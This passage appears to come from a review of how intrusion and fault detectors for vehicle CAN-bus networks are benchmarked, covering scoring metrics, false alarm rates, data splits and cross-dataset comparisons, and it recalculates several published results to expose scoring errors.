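In a fabrication attack, some frames are false and others are genuine, so it makes sense to label each frame. When a spark plug loses power, however, every frame is genuine, and most of the values are probably correct, because the sensors are accurately measuring an engine that runs badly. This anomaly can only be labelled as a time interval, so a benchmark for both faults and attacks would have to score intervals, or at least convert the frame labels into intervals first.

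None of the six datasets in the table contains both faults and cyberattacks. Oak Ridge comes closest as an institution, since three of the researchers behind the Ford recordings also helped create the *Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer (ROAD) CAN Intrusion Dataset* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2020). Simply merging the two datasets would be a mistake, because a program trained to tell faults from attacks could succeed just by identifying which dataset a recording came from. ROAD's car is undisclosed and its wheels were turning during the attacks, while the Ford stood still.

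Liu and colleagues' generated Ethernet traffic does contain both, with separate labels, while the VeReMi Extension contains both without marking which is which.

Even if a rig produced both faults and attacks, its recordings might not show which one occurred. A recording from the Clausthal rig in which the accelerator position is 10% too high could be labelled as a fault or an attack, because a masquerade attacker could send the same values at the same rate.

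## How should a detector be scored, and when does a high score mean nothing?

Anomalies are rare in most vehicle data, so a detector can be right nearly all the time without finding any. Two other measures avoid this problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies that raise an alarm and the share of normal cases that don't. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives:

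balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The detector in the earlier example, with 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 40 false positives and 9,860 true negatives, has a balanced accuracy of (0.80 + 0.996) / 2 = 0.90 and an MCC of 0.73. A detector that never raises an alarm has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Its MCC is 0 / 0, which by convention counts as 0.

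Unlike F1, MCC also stays the same when true positives and true negatives are swapped, an error Koltai and colleagues found in a published table. It would remain 0.73 in the example because the two counts are interchangeable in the formula.

The next table shows why no single number is enough. It gives the scores of one hypothetical detector, which catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal cases, on four datasets that differ only in how common anomalies are.

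| Share of anomalies | Accuracy | Accuracy of a silent detector | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 50% | 0.945 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 90% | 0.945 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 99% | 0.945 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.945 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Accuracy rises as a larger share of the alarms are false, and in the last two rows the silent detector scores higher than the working one. Balanced accuracy is the same in every row, which makes it suitable for comparing tests with different shares of anomalies, but it doesn't show that 92% of the alarms in the last row are false. F1 and MCC fall as the alarms become less reliable, so they describe the alarms better. However, when either differs between two datasets, the reason may only be the share of anomalies in each. Papers should therefore publish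 the four counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### False alarms per hour

A false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm. If a detector judges every frame on a bus that carries 2,000 frames a second, even a rate of 0.1% causes 2,000 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 7,200 false alarms an hour. For one false alarm an hour, the rate would have to be about one in 7.2 million. On the Scania trucks, with over 10,000 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% would cause more than 36,000 false alarms an hour.

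Rates this small can round to zero in a table. In one of the tests that Lampe and Meng ran on can-train-and-test, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) wrongly flagged 102 of 6,746,071 normal frames. The table gives its false-positive rate as 0.0000. At 2,000 frames a second, the actual rate would produce about 109 false alarms an hour.

A vehicle could warn the driver only after the detector has flagged three frames in a row with the same ID. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame would then produce a false warning about once in 140 hours. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an emergency stop can make many successive frames look strange, so only a test on long recordings of normal driving can establish how often false warnings occur.

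Solaas and colleagues counted 86 uses of accuracy in their 203 papers, but only 33 of the false-positive rate.

### A top score without a single alarm

Lampe and Meng published results for 17 models on can-train-and-test, the dataset with four vehicles and separate tests for new vehicles and new attacks. One model, a clustering method called BIRCH, never raised an alarm, yet they describe its performance as exceptional. The calculation below isn't in their preprint, but anyone can repeat it with the counts in its appendix.

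The first test in the fourth part of the dataset has 6,746,071 normal frames and 149,222 attack frames, so 97.84% are normal. A silent detector treats every frame as normal. If "normal" is the positive class, its precision is 0.9784 and its recall is 1, which gives:

F1 for normal frames = 2 × 0.9784 × 1 / (0.9784 + 1) = 0.9891

F1 for attack frames = 0

Class-weighted F1 averages the two according to how common each class is:

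0.9784 × 0.9891 + 0.0216 × 0 = 0.9677

The preprint reports an F1 of 0.9677 for BIRCH and zero for the linear support vector machine, although the two models have the same accuracy. The appendix lists zero true positives and zero false positives for both, so neither model flagged any frames as attacks. The F1 scores differ because the one for BIRCH is class-weighted, while the one for the support vector machine is calculated for attack frames alone.

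The same split runs through all the results. Eleven models have class-weighted scores and six have scores for attack frames only, probably because of different settings in the scoring software. Recalculating some of them by the same methods turns the ranking upside down:

| Model | Published F1 | Class-weighted F1 | F1 for attack frames | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.6229 | 0.9859 | 0.6229 | 0.66 |
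| Random forest | 0.4566 | 0.9807 | 0.4566 | 0.54 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.9722 | 0.9722 | 0.1712 | 0.28 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.9715 | 0.9715 | 0.1447 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9677 | 0.9677 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| BIRCH | 0.9677 | 0.9677 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0.9677 | 0 | 0 |

The decision tree and the random forest are the best models in this table by either method, but Lampe and Meng list both among the models that did badly. Their list of top models includes logistic regression, which found only 44 of the 149,222 attack frames. BIRCH raised no alarm in any of its 16 tests, yet it has the highest published F1 in two of the four tests that the preprint examines most closely.

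The counts contain another error. For local outlier factor and linear regression, the attack frames in this test add up to 13,799, the total for the corresponding test in the second part of the dataset, instead of 149,222. The results for these two models therefore seem to be listed under the wrong parts. Koltai and colleagues used a similar check to correct the interchanged counts, comparing them with the dataset's known ratio of attack to normal traffic.

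The recordings are just as useful despite these errors in the published scores, but the errors undermine an argument for the dataset. Lampe and Meng take the average F1 of about 0.50 as a sign that can-train-and-test distinguishes good detectors from bad ones. Some of the spread comes from the scoring alone, since two models that behaved identically received scores 0.97 apart.

Later work from the same group also relies on F1. *can-sleuth* (2024) reports that eight of 16 models have an average F1 above 0.9 on can-train-and-test. That would be a good result if F1 were calculated for attack frames alone, but BIRCH's class-weighted F1 was at least 0.961 in every test where it raised no alarms. Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025), in *can-sleuth*, use the standard deviation of detectors' F1 scores to measure how well a dataset separates the detectors. The standard deviation is 0.239 for a newer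 version of can-train-and-test and 0.225 for Car-Hacking. The comparison makes sense only if F1 is defined the same way for every model.

### Are new vehicles harder than new attacks?

Lampe and Meng also averaged the F1 scores for each type of test in the first part of the dataset. The average was lowest for unknown vehicles with known attacks, so they suggest that unknown vehicles may disrupt detectors more than unknown attacks do. The averages can't support this, because they mix the two kinds of F1.

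| Test | Attack frames | Class-weighted F1 of a silent detector | Published average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle, known attacks | 1.1% | 0.983 | 0.498 |
| New vehicle, known attacks | 2.5% | 0.962 | 0.421 |
| Known vehicle, new attacks | 0.2% | 0.997 | 0.458 |
| New vehicle, new attacks | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.447 |

For a model that raises few alarms, class-weighted F1 is lowest in the second test because that test has the most attack frames. F1 for attack frames tends to be higher there, since precision falls when attacks are rarer. The average combines these opposite effects with any real difference in difficulty, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

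Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of attack frames, so it allows a fairer comparison. The appendix gives these values for the decision tree:

| Part of the dataset | Known vehicle, known attacks | New vehicle, known attacks | Known vehicle, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

New vehicles are harder in parts 2 and 4, new attacks are harder in part 3, and in part 1 the tree barely works even on familiar data. The random forest shows the same pattern. The suspicion about new vehicles could still be right, particularly for false alarms. In part 4, the tree wrongly flags 0.03% of normal frames on a known vehicle and 40% on a new one.

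### Judging windows instead of frames

Many detectors classify windows of traffic rather than single frames, and a window usually counts as anomalous if it contains any false frame. This labeling rule changes the score even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a one-minute recording at 2,000 frames a second contains a five-second masquerade attack on frame 0x1A0, with 250 false frames. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a useless detector that always raises an alarm.

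| Unit judged | Anomalous units | F1 of constant alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 250 of 120,000 | 0.004 |
| One-second window | 5 of 60 | 0.15 |
| Ten-second window, attack spans two | 2 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Whole recording | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

An F1 of 0.5 would be remarkable for single frames in this recording but meaningless for ten-second windows. The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on whether the detector judges frames or windows. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector causes 7,200 false alarms an hour if it judges single frames and 3.6 if it judges one-second windows.

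The labelling rule also affects the score. If a window counts as anomalous only when most of its frames are false, this whole attack would be labelled normal traffic, because a window of 100 frames during the attack contains only two or three false ones.

### Thresholds and the test labels

Researchers sometimes try many alarm thresholds on the test data and report the best F1 score. Nobody could choose a threshold this way in a vehicle, because the data there has no labels.

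Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 can raise the score a lot. Any detector flags every row if its threshold is low enough, so its best F1 is at least what it would get by flagging every row. In Oak Ridge's recording of the Ford with the interrupted injector, 47% of the rows are labelled as faulty, so a detector that produces random numbers would reach an F1 of at least 2 × 0.47 / 1.47 = 0.64 with the best threshold. For the spark plug recording, this minimum is 0.68.

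In a fair test, the threshold and all other settings are chosen on separate data and stay fixed during the test. The threshold could, for example, be the level that only one normal window in 10,000 exceeds. Lampe and Meng tried several settings for their models and published those with the highest F1. Where they used the class-weighted F1, this choice could even favour settings with which a detector rarely raises an alarm.

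Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. This is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector in a car needs one threshold, and the area doesn't show whether anyone could have chosen a good one in advance.

### Splitting a recording

A random split can inflate a detector's score even when windows don't overlap. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into k parts, train on all but one and test on the remaining part, then repeat this until each part has served as the test. If they assign the rows of the Ford recordings to five parts at random, a typical test row has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. The rows are a tenth of a second apart and each faulty period lasts at least four seconds, so that neighbour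 almost always has the same label and probably has similar values. A detector can therefore do well by looking up the nearest example.

Hespeler and colleagues reject this method for time series because it can also train a detector on later data and test it on earlier data. They use the Ford recordings to compare two methods that keep the data in order. Walk-forward validation trains on everything up to a certain time and tests on what follows. Sliding-window validation also tests on later data, but drops the oldest training data as the window moves forward.

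The sliding window gave a higher median area under the precision-recall curve than walk-forward validation, and its results varied less from one test to the next. The effect was strongest for deep neural networks, while random forests were fairly stable. A paper could therefore report a better score by using the sliding window, even with the same detector and data.

A higher score doesn't make the sliding window the more accurate test. If its windows overlap, successive tests share data, so their results would agree more closely anyway. The recordings also contain only six and five faults, so a test period may include just one or two. The study does establish that a benchmark has to specify the split exactly, because different splits "in order of time" can still give different results.

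### An alarm that comes too late

None of these scores measures how long a detector takes to raise the alarm. Suppose one detector flags only the first second of the five-second masquerade attack and another flags only the last. They have the same recall and F1, but a car at 30 m/s travels 120 m further before the second detector reacts.

Some of the delay comes from the detection method itself. A detector that classifies one-second windows can't raise an alarm until the window ends, so an attack that starts at the beginning of a window goes unreported for a full second. Frame 0x1A0 arrives every 20 milliseconds, so a detector that waits for three suspicious frames in a row can raise an alarm 40 milliseconds after the first. For a frame sent once a second, the same rule would take two seconds.

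An average detection delay can also mislead, because it leaves out missed attacks. A detector that finds only the obvious attacks may look fast, so researchers should report the number of missed attacks next to the delay. A stuck sensor may also give correct readings at first, so a benchmark that measures delay from the moment of the fault would penalise a detector for time when the readings were still correct.

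Solaas and colleagues looked for detection delay in the papers they reviewed, but none of the five most common metrics in those papers measures it.

### Trying a trivial detector first

All these precautions fail if the dataset makes the anomalies obvious. The simplest check is to run a trivial detector and see how well it does. For CAN attacks, this could be a rule that flags unknown IDs or counts frames.

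Fault data needs different scoring rules. Every fault in the LiU-ICE engine dataset starts about 120 seconds into the run, so a timer that raises an alarm at that point would have an F1 of about 0.96 over all 25 runs, including the two without faults. Its MCC would be about 0.66, the same as the decision tree's in the table above. MCC can show that a detector never raises an alarm, but not that it relies on a shortcut that does predict the labels.

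*On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems*, an analysis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, examines the rules that human-readable decision trees learn from common CAN datasets. Many of the datasets contain only simple attacks that are easy to tell apart from normal traffic, and the trees had learned statistical quirks of each dataset rather than patterns that would identify attacks in general. This finding covers detectors that judge one frame at a time, so it doesn't show that detectors which follow a signal over time have the same weakness.

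Such quirks are a known problem throughout security research. Koltai and colleagues cite work showing that recording, processing and labelling can all leave traces in a dataset, and that these traces can let even unintended baselines score surprisingly well.

A dataset can be good even if a trivial detector scores well on it. Floods are real attacks, and if a one-line rule catches them, a manufacturer should use the rule and save the computing power. But researchers who propose a complicated detector then have to show that it catches something the rule misses. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid it, for example by flooding the bus with an ID that the car normally uses.

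A detector that beats the trivial one may still have learned only the attacks in its training data. In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) call the near-perfect scores of detectors for ordinary computer networks an "illusion of model efficacy" and argue that these scores lose their value when the detectors face unseen attacks. The tests with new attacks in can-train-and-test can check for this problem in CAN detectors.

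## Do results on one dataset hold on another?

Most researchers test a new detector on one dataset or a few, so readers have to guess whether its score would hold for another car. Checking this properly means running the same code on several datasets, which few groups have done. Researchers more often compare several detectors on a single dataset, and even then the ranking can change from one attack to the next.

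### Several detectors, one dataset

For *A Framework for Consistent and Repeatable Controller Area Network IDS Evaluation* (2022), Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues ran eight detectors on HCRL's Car-Hacking recordings and scored them all with the same metrics. (Koltai and colleagues write that the data was OTIDS, but the frame counts match Car-Hacking.) Seven of the detectors learned from normal traffic only. The eighth, a neural network, had an advantage because it trained on 80% of the attack data.

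A detector based on message frequency had an F1 of 0.99 on random frames but about 0.1 on false engine speeds and gears. A detector that adds up small deviations until they exceed a limit had an F1 of 0.65 on random frames and 1.0 on the other three attacks. Agbaje and colleagues conclude that neural networks and methods that model the order of IDs as a graph suit CAN data best. Their results only partly support this, because the graph method didn't reach 1.0 on any attack.

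In 2021, Blevins and colleagues compared four timing detectors on the subtler attacks in ROAD, according to *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection*, a 2024 review of such comparisons. Two simple detectors, one using the average gap between frames and the other sorting the gaps into bins, did better than two that fitted a probability curve to the gaps. They left out the masquerade attacks, which timing detectors can't be expected to catch.

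Before writing the review, Sharmin, Mansor and two colleagues tested six detectors on ROAD, this time with masquerades. *Comparative evaluation of anomaly-based controller area network IDS* (2023) reports that two approaches did relatively well, mainly against fabrication attacks. One tracks how often messages appear, and the other measures entropy, or how unpredictable the traffic is. The remaining detectors had low MCC scores.

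The 2025 survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* examined 53 detectors and rebuilt those that could be compared, but again tested them on only one dataset.

### Eight timing detectors on two cars

Pollicino and colleagues used OTIDS and their own Ventus dataset. Ventus contains about 90 minutes of normal driving in a Volvo V40. On its test bench, the group attacked ten IDs, some sent every 10 milliseconds and others as rarely as once a second. They added between 1 and 100 false frames a second, which gave 350 attack recordings. Another 70 recordings have one ID removed completely.

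Eight published timing detectors, all recoded for the comparison, ranked differently from one dataset to another even though their settings were tuned separately for each dataset. A detector published by Taylor and colleagues in 2015 found none of the false frames in Ventus but was one of the two best on OTIDS. Cho and Shin's detector, which tracks small differences between the clocks of the sending ECUs, caught some of the attacks in Ventus but none in OTIDS.

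The OTIDS half of this comparison is weak evidence, though. Pollicino and colleagues had to make their own labels from HCRL's description, and found only the impersonation attack usable. They assumed that it starts after 250 seconds and that every later frame with the target ID is false. Verma and colleagues dispute both assumptions. If they are right, many frames labelled as false were genuine, and the attack was already under way in the first five seconds of the recording, from which one of the detectors learned normal timing.

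The result is clearer within Ventus alone, where the better of two detectors depended on the attack rate. One detector tolerates only small deviations from the usual interval between frames, while the other raises an alarm when an interval is less than half its usual length. The stricter detector did better when the attacker added up to ten frames a second, and the more tolerant one did better from 25 a second, so a dataset with only one attack rate would have favoured one of them.

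### Contradictory verdicts from different studies

Some detectors performed very differently across several of these comparisons. *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* summarises studies by Ji and colleagues (2018) and Stabili and colleagues (2021), who tested older detectors on their own simulated attacks.

| What the detector checks | Good result | Poor result |
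|---|---|---|
| Clocks of the sending ECUs | Best of four methods (Ji and colleagues) | F1 of 0 on OTIDS (Pollicino and colleagues) |
| Order of IDs | Effective in every attack scenario (Stabili and colleagues) | Recall of 33% on false engine speeds and 42% on false gears in Car-Hacking (Agbaje and colleagues) |
| Entropy | Among the better methods on ROAD (Sharmin and colleagues) | Recall of 6% or less on every attack in Car-Hacking (Agbaje and colleagues) |

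Some of the difference in results may come from the detectors rather than the datasets, because each group wrote its own version and chose its own settings.

The 2024 review covers 13 comparisons and describes each by five choices: the type of detector, the attacks, the source of the traffic, the metrics, and whether the detector ran on recorded or live traffic. Few researchers consider the last choice, but it can change the result. In one study, a detector did worse live on a test bench than on a recording from the same bench. In another, three commercial detectors ran in test vehicles, and their makers could adjust them between two rounds of testing. The results generally improved in the second round, but none of the three caught every attack.

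The review also lists two studies that each used three datasets; Koltai and colleagues leave both studies out of their overview of earlier work. The Eindhoven group found in 2019 that most of its eight detectors caught only attacks that changed the traffic drastically, and that they raised too many false alarms. Swessi and Idoudi tested 11 methods, each combining several models, on random-frame attacks from the Survival Analysis, Car-Hacking and ROAD datasets, and generally found very high accuracy. Good results can therefore hold on other datasets, at least for crude attacks.

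### Five methods and seven datasets

In June 2026, Koltai and colleagues published the broadest of these tests. They converted seven public CAN datasets to a common format, trained five detection methods on normal traffic only, and released their code. Three of the methods work on frames:

- The sequence method learns which short runs of IDs occur in normal traffic. A run that doesn't match what it has learned raises an alarm.
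- The one-class method learns a boundary around normal traffic from the IDs, their frequency and other statistics. It treats anything outside the boundary as an anomaly.
- The association-rule method groups messages into typical states of the vehicle and learns which states occur together within a short time. Traffic that breaks these rules raises an alarm.

The other two work on decoded signals, and both use an autoencoder trained to compress normal data and rebuild it:

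- CANShield arranges the recent values of several signals in a grid, as if they were an image. When it rebuilds the grid badly, it raises an alarm.
- CANet follows each ID with a separate neural network that has a memory, then combines the outputs to rebuild all the signals. Large differences between the rebuilt and actual values count as anomalies.

No method ran on all seven datasets. Koltai and colleagues tested the three frame methods on false frames in six datasets, and the two signal methods on altered signal values in SynCAN, ROAD and CrySyS. The frame methods had these MCC scores, in percent:

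| Test data | Sequence | One-class | Association-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 0 | 77.6 | 0 |
| Eindhoven, Opel | – | 80.8 | 0.2 |
| Eindhoven, Renault | 22.0 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Eindhoven, bench | 26.3 | 80.6 | 45.3 |
| Car-Hacking | 46.9 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| CrySyS | 89.1 | 94.4 | 96.7 |
| DAGA | 99.6 | 10.1 | 56.2 |
| ROAD | 11.6 | 93.3 | 27.0 |

(The table leaves out the sequence method's score on the Opel because the balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC published for it can't all come from the same set of results.)

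Each method performs best on at least one dataset. The sequence method is almost perfect on DAGA but nearly useless on ROAD. The one-class method scores 93.3% on ROAD but only 10.1% on DAGA.

Koltai and colleagues point out that every method did well on the data from its original evaluation. The researchers who proposed the sequence method also made DAGA, and CANet comes from the same paper as SynCAN. These good results needn't involve cheating, since researchers naturally develop a method until it works on the data they have.

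The signal methods also did much worse away from SynCAN:

| Test data | CANet, F1 | CANet, balanced accuracy | CANShield, F1 | CANShield, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCAN | 87.8% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 91.5% |
| ROAD | 15.6% | 69.7% | 65.7% | 76.2% |
| CrySyS | 30.8% | 66.0% | 26.5% | 58.8% |

Koltai and colleagues suspect that CANet suits SynCAN because the simulated signals are few and behave alike. ROAD's signals are more numerous and varied, and CANet compresses them all into one shared representation of the traffic. This explanation is plausible, but Koltai and colleagues haven't tested it by changing CANet's design.

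### How solid are the reversals?

On OTIDS, the sequence and association-rule methods have a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% and an MCC of 0, but F1 scores of 58% and 80%, which means that they raised an alarm all the time. Given the problems with OTIDS's labels, the MCCs of 0 may be due as much to the dataset as to the methods. The sequence method's 11.6% on ROAD is better evidence that its success on DAGA does not always hold on other datasets.

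The one-class method's failure on DAGA is also doubtful. The share of attacks in a test can be calculated from balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC. The published scores imply that attacks made up about 98% of the DAGA cases this method classified, compared with about 85% for the other two methods. The shares differ because Koltai and colleagues scored some methods on single messages and others on windows, depending on what each method allowed.

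They used one-second windows and found that DAGA has hardly any attack-free windows of that length. A detector that always raised an alarm would therefore have an F1 of about 99%, higher than the one-class method's 97.8%. The method clearly did badly, but a test with so little normal traffic can't show how often it would raise false alarms on the road.

If DAGA is excluded, the one-class method is never more than about three percentage points behind the best method in the table. Its rank is therefore more stable than the comparison between DAGA and ROAD suggests. It isn't necessarily the best of the three, because windows can be easier to judge than single messages.

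CANet's F1 score falls from 87.8% on SynCAN to 15.6% on ROAD, but part of that drop comes from the different share of attacks in the two tests. By the same calculation, about 16% of the cases in the SynCAN test were attacks, compared with 5% in the ROAD test, and a smaller share lowers F1 but not balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy still falls considerably, from 91% to 70%.

The choice of threshold made some scores too high. For methods that give each case an anomaly score, Koltai and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 on the test data. When they also tried CANet with thresholds at fixed quantiles of its scores, its F1 was at most 8.8% on ROAD and 6.4% on CrySyS, compared with 15.6% and 30.8% in the main results.

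Default settings may have made other scores too low. Koltai and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers, because a detector that needs elaborate tuning for every car would be hard to use in practice. They also tried other settings for the two signal methods and describe the improvements as minor. CANet improved only slightly, but CANShield's MCC on ROAD rose from 50% in the main comparison to 68% with the best settings, which was still well below its 84% on SynCAN.

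### The same attacks on two cars

The datasets differ in the car, the attacks, the driving and the labels, so a change in score between two of them has many possible causes. The Eindhoven data allows a better comparison because it contains recordings from an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio with the same attacks added to both.

The association-rule method had an F1 of 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault, while the one-class method had 79% and 85%. The one-class method was far better on the Opel and slightly worse on the Renault, although the attacks were the same. Judging by its other scores, the association-rule method raised an alarm almost constantly on the Opel, but on the Renault it caught about 80% of the attacks with no false alarms.

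Koltai and colleagues conclude that the cars' normal traffic probably caused the difference. It could also be that one car's training recordings covered normal driving better, and two cars are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers can hold an attack constant like this only because a recording doesn't react to it. When Lampe and Meng sent false frames into real vehicles, their 2011 Chevrolet Impala tolerated extremely high rates, but their 2016 Chevrolet Silverado shut out the attacking device within a couple of seconds unless they sent frames much more slowly. They had to find the best rate for each vehicle, so the same attack can look quite different in two real cars.

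### Which attacks the methods missed

Koltai and colleagues also grouped the attacks from all the datasets by type and calculated an F1 for each group, in percent:

| Attack | Sequence | One-class | Association-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40.7 | 94.2 | 86.1 |
| Random frames | 14.6 | 43.1 | 79.0 |
| False frames with a chosen ID | 29.0 | 90.4 | 65.2 |
| Altered signal | 36.5 | 33.8 | 69.7 |
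| Diagnostic messages | 20.4 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| Replay | 26.3 | 2.7 | 50.7 |
| Suspension | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.5 |

Suspension attacks were the hardest for the sequence and association-rule methods, while the one-class method did even worse on replays. The methods in the table mostly look for frames that shouldn't be there, but a detector designed to find missing frames can work well. One that Pollicino and colleagues rebuilt checks only for frames that fail to arrive. It allows each ID between two and eight times its usual interval, depending on how regular the ID is. On the recordings with a removed ID, it flagged close to 100% of the missing frames.

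The scoring rule may also have contributed. Koltai and colleagues count a window as an attack if it contains at least one malicious message, but a suspension attack doesn't add any messages.

Since the methods have different weaknesses, Koltai and colleagues recommend combining several simple detectors instead of searching for one that catches everything. For example, the association-rule method could catch replays that the one-class method misses. The combination would also produce the false alarms of both. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of normal windows, and they rarely flag the same ones, together they wrongly flag almost 0.2%.

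### Retraining a detector or moving it to another car

In their cross-dataset evaluation, Koltai and colleagues trained each method separately on the normal traffic of each dataset, rather than training it on one car and testing it on another. Their results therefore show whether a method works on another dataset after retraining, which is what a manufacturer needs to know when it adapts a detector to a new car model.

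Pollicino and colleagues also tuned their detectors' settings for each dataset, so the changes in ranking they found can't simply be due to settings that suited only one of the cars.

Moving a trained detector to another car without any changes is much harder. In can-train-and-test, for example, the decision tree raised false alarms on a new vehicle. A detector could easily fail this test and still work well in every car after retraining. Researchers should therefore state whether they moved the trained detector unchanged, retrained it with the same settings, or retrained and tuned it.

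### Errors found by rebuilding a detector

Koltai and colleagues had planned to include a sixth method, a timing detector called SAIDuCANT. Olufowobi and colleagues published it in 2020, in the widely cited paper whose table swaps the true positives and true negatives. Koltai's team found the mistake only because they had rebuilt the detector and recalculated its scores. The corrected results were substantially different, so they left the method out.

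Pollicino and colleagues had already run into other problems with SAIDuCANT. The published algorithm needs the exact interval between messages, although the paper treats this as unknown. It also updates a value that predicts when the next message will arrive, but doesn't pass the update on. After they corrected this, an injected frame could put the detector out of step with the genuine traffic, which caused thousands of false alarms. They had to add a safeguard that the original paper doesn't mention. Someone else rebuilding the detector might have solved the problem differently and reported a different score for SAIDuCANT.

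SAIDuCANT is one of several such cases. None of the papers describing the eight detectors came with code, and several left out details that affect the results. For example, the paper on Taylor and colleagues' detector gives no alarm threshold, and Cho and Shin's leaves out a starting value that strongly affects detection. Rebuilding the detectors also revealed that two groups had, in the same year, published what seems to be the same rule for detecting injected frames.

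Shared code doesn't prevent mistakes. Agbaje and colleagues built their framework to make evaluations consistent, yet two F1 scores in their table don't match the precision and recall printed above them. One is 0.97, although a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.10 would give 0.18. The precision is probably a misprint for 1.0. Koltai and colleagues' scores for the Opel are also contradictory, but other researchers can run the published code to find out what happened.

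### Why a benchmark needs several datasets

Of the three frame methods, the sequence method performs best on DAGA, the association-rule method on Car-Hacking, and the one-class method on ROAD. The choice of a single benchmark would therefore determine which method ranked first. Relying on one dataset would also encourage later groups to tune their detectors to one car and one set of attacks.

Koltai and colleagues want researchers to report results from several datasets and vehicles, with separate scores for each type of attack. Their own study shows that every method should also be evaluated on the same units, since a change in ranking may otherwise come from the scoring.

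Adding datasets helps only if they are sound and differ in useful ways. OTIDS adds another car but lacks reliable labels. Combining Car-Hacking with Survival Analysis would cover several cars but hardly any subtle attacks.

Results from different datasets should also be kept separate. The association-rule method was nearly perfect on Car-Hacking and CrySyS but no better than chance on OTIDS and the Opel, so a manufacturer would need to know which of these its own cars resemble. The method's average MCC over the eight rows of the table above is about 51%, which suggests a mediocre detector and obscures this difference.

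## What do the public datasets leave out, and who could maintain a better benchmark?

Public data is plentiful for some kinds of anomaly and missing for others. The table below labels an anomaly "real" if it happened on physical hardware during the recording, even if a researcher caused it on purpose; "simulated" if a program generated it or somebody edited it into a recording afterwards; and "absent" if none of the main public datasets contains it. A dash marks combinations that make no sense for sensor readings.

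| Data source | False messages added | Messages stopped | False data in place of genuine data | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN bus | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Automotive Ethernet | Real | Simulated | Absent | Simulated |
| V2X messages | Simulated | Absent | Simulated | Simulated |
| Engine and motion sensors | – | – | Simulated | Real |
| Cameras and lidar | – | – | Absent | Simulated |

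Some entries marked "real" contain very little data. The real Ethernet data consists of one video frame replayed over and over, and the real data on CAN bus faults comes mainly from 11 power cuts in a stationary Ford. The column for false data in place of genuine data, which includes masquerade attacks, has no real entries.

### Which gaps matter most

The next table ranks eight gaps in the public datasets by how much each one limits the conclusions researchers can draw. The order is a judgement, especially in the lower half.

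| | Missing data | What researchers can't conclude | Closest public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thousands of hours of normal driving | Whether false alarms are rare enough for everyday use | 17 hours from one car (CAN-MIRGU) |
| 2 | Masquerades carried out live | Whether detectors that catch edited masquerades would catch real ones | Edited recordings (ROAD, CrySyS, CAN-MIRGU) |
| 3 | The same attacks on many vehicles | How much a score depends on the car | Four vehicles (can-train-and-test) |
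| 4 | Faults and attacks on one vehicle | Whether a detector can tell them apart | Generated Ethernet traffic |
| 5 | Attacks on newer networks | Whether results from classical CAN carry over | One video attack, a few simulated protocol violations |
| 6 | Network and sensor data on one clock | Whether a camera or radar can expose a false message | None |
| 7 | Attacks by real criminals | Whether researchers' attacks resemble them | None |
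| 8 | Attacks at stated levels of automation | How a car that drives itself would react | One car with these functions switched off (CAN-MIRGU) |

Normal driving comes first because a manufacturer can't install even an excellent detector without knowing how often it will raise false alarms. Suppose the limit is one false alarm per 1,000 hours. By the calculation used earlier for Survival Analysis, a detector would have to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. That is 176 times as much normal driving as Rajapaksha and colleagues recorded for CAN-MIRGU. Even at that limit, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. This gap should also be the easiest to close, because recording normal driving doesn't require staging attacks.

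Even a small dataset of live masquerades would help. Koltai and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such attacks, so recording them is possible. A group could carry out a few masquerades live, make edited versions of the same attacks, and run detectors on both to find out whether the edited versions are a fair substitute. The group should also measure the bus voltages. Some detectors use them to recognise which ECU sent a frame, as *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* explains, and an ordinary log of frames doesn't contain them.

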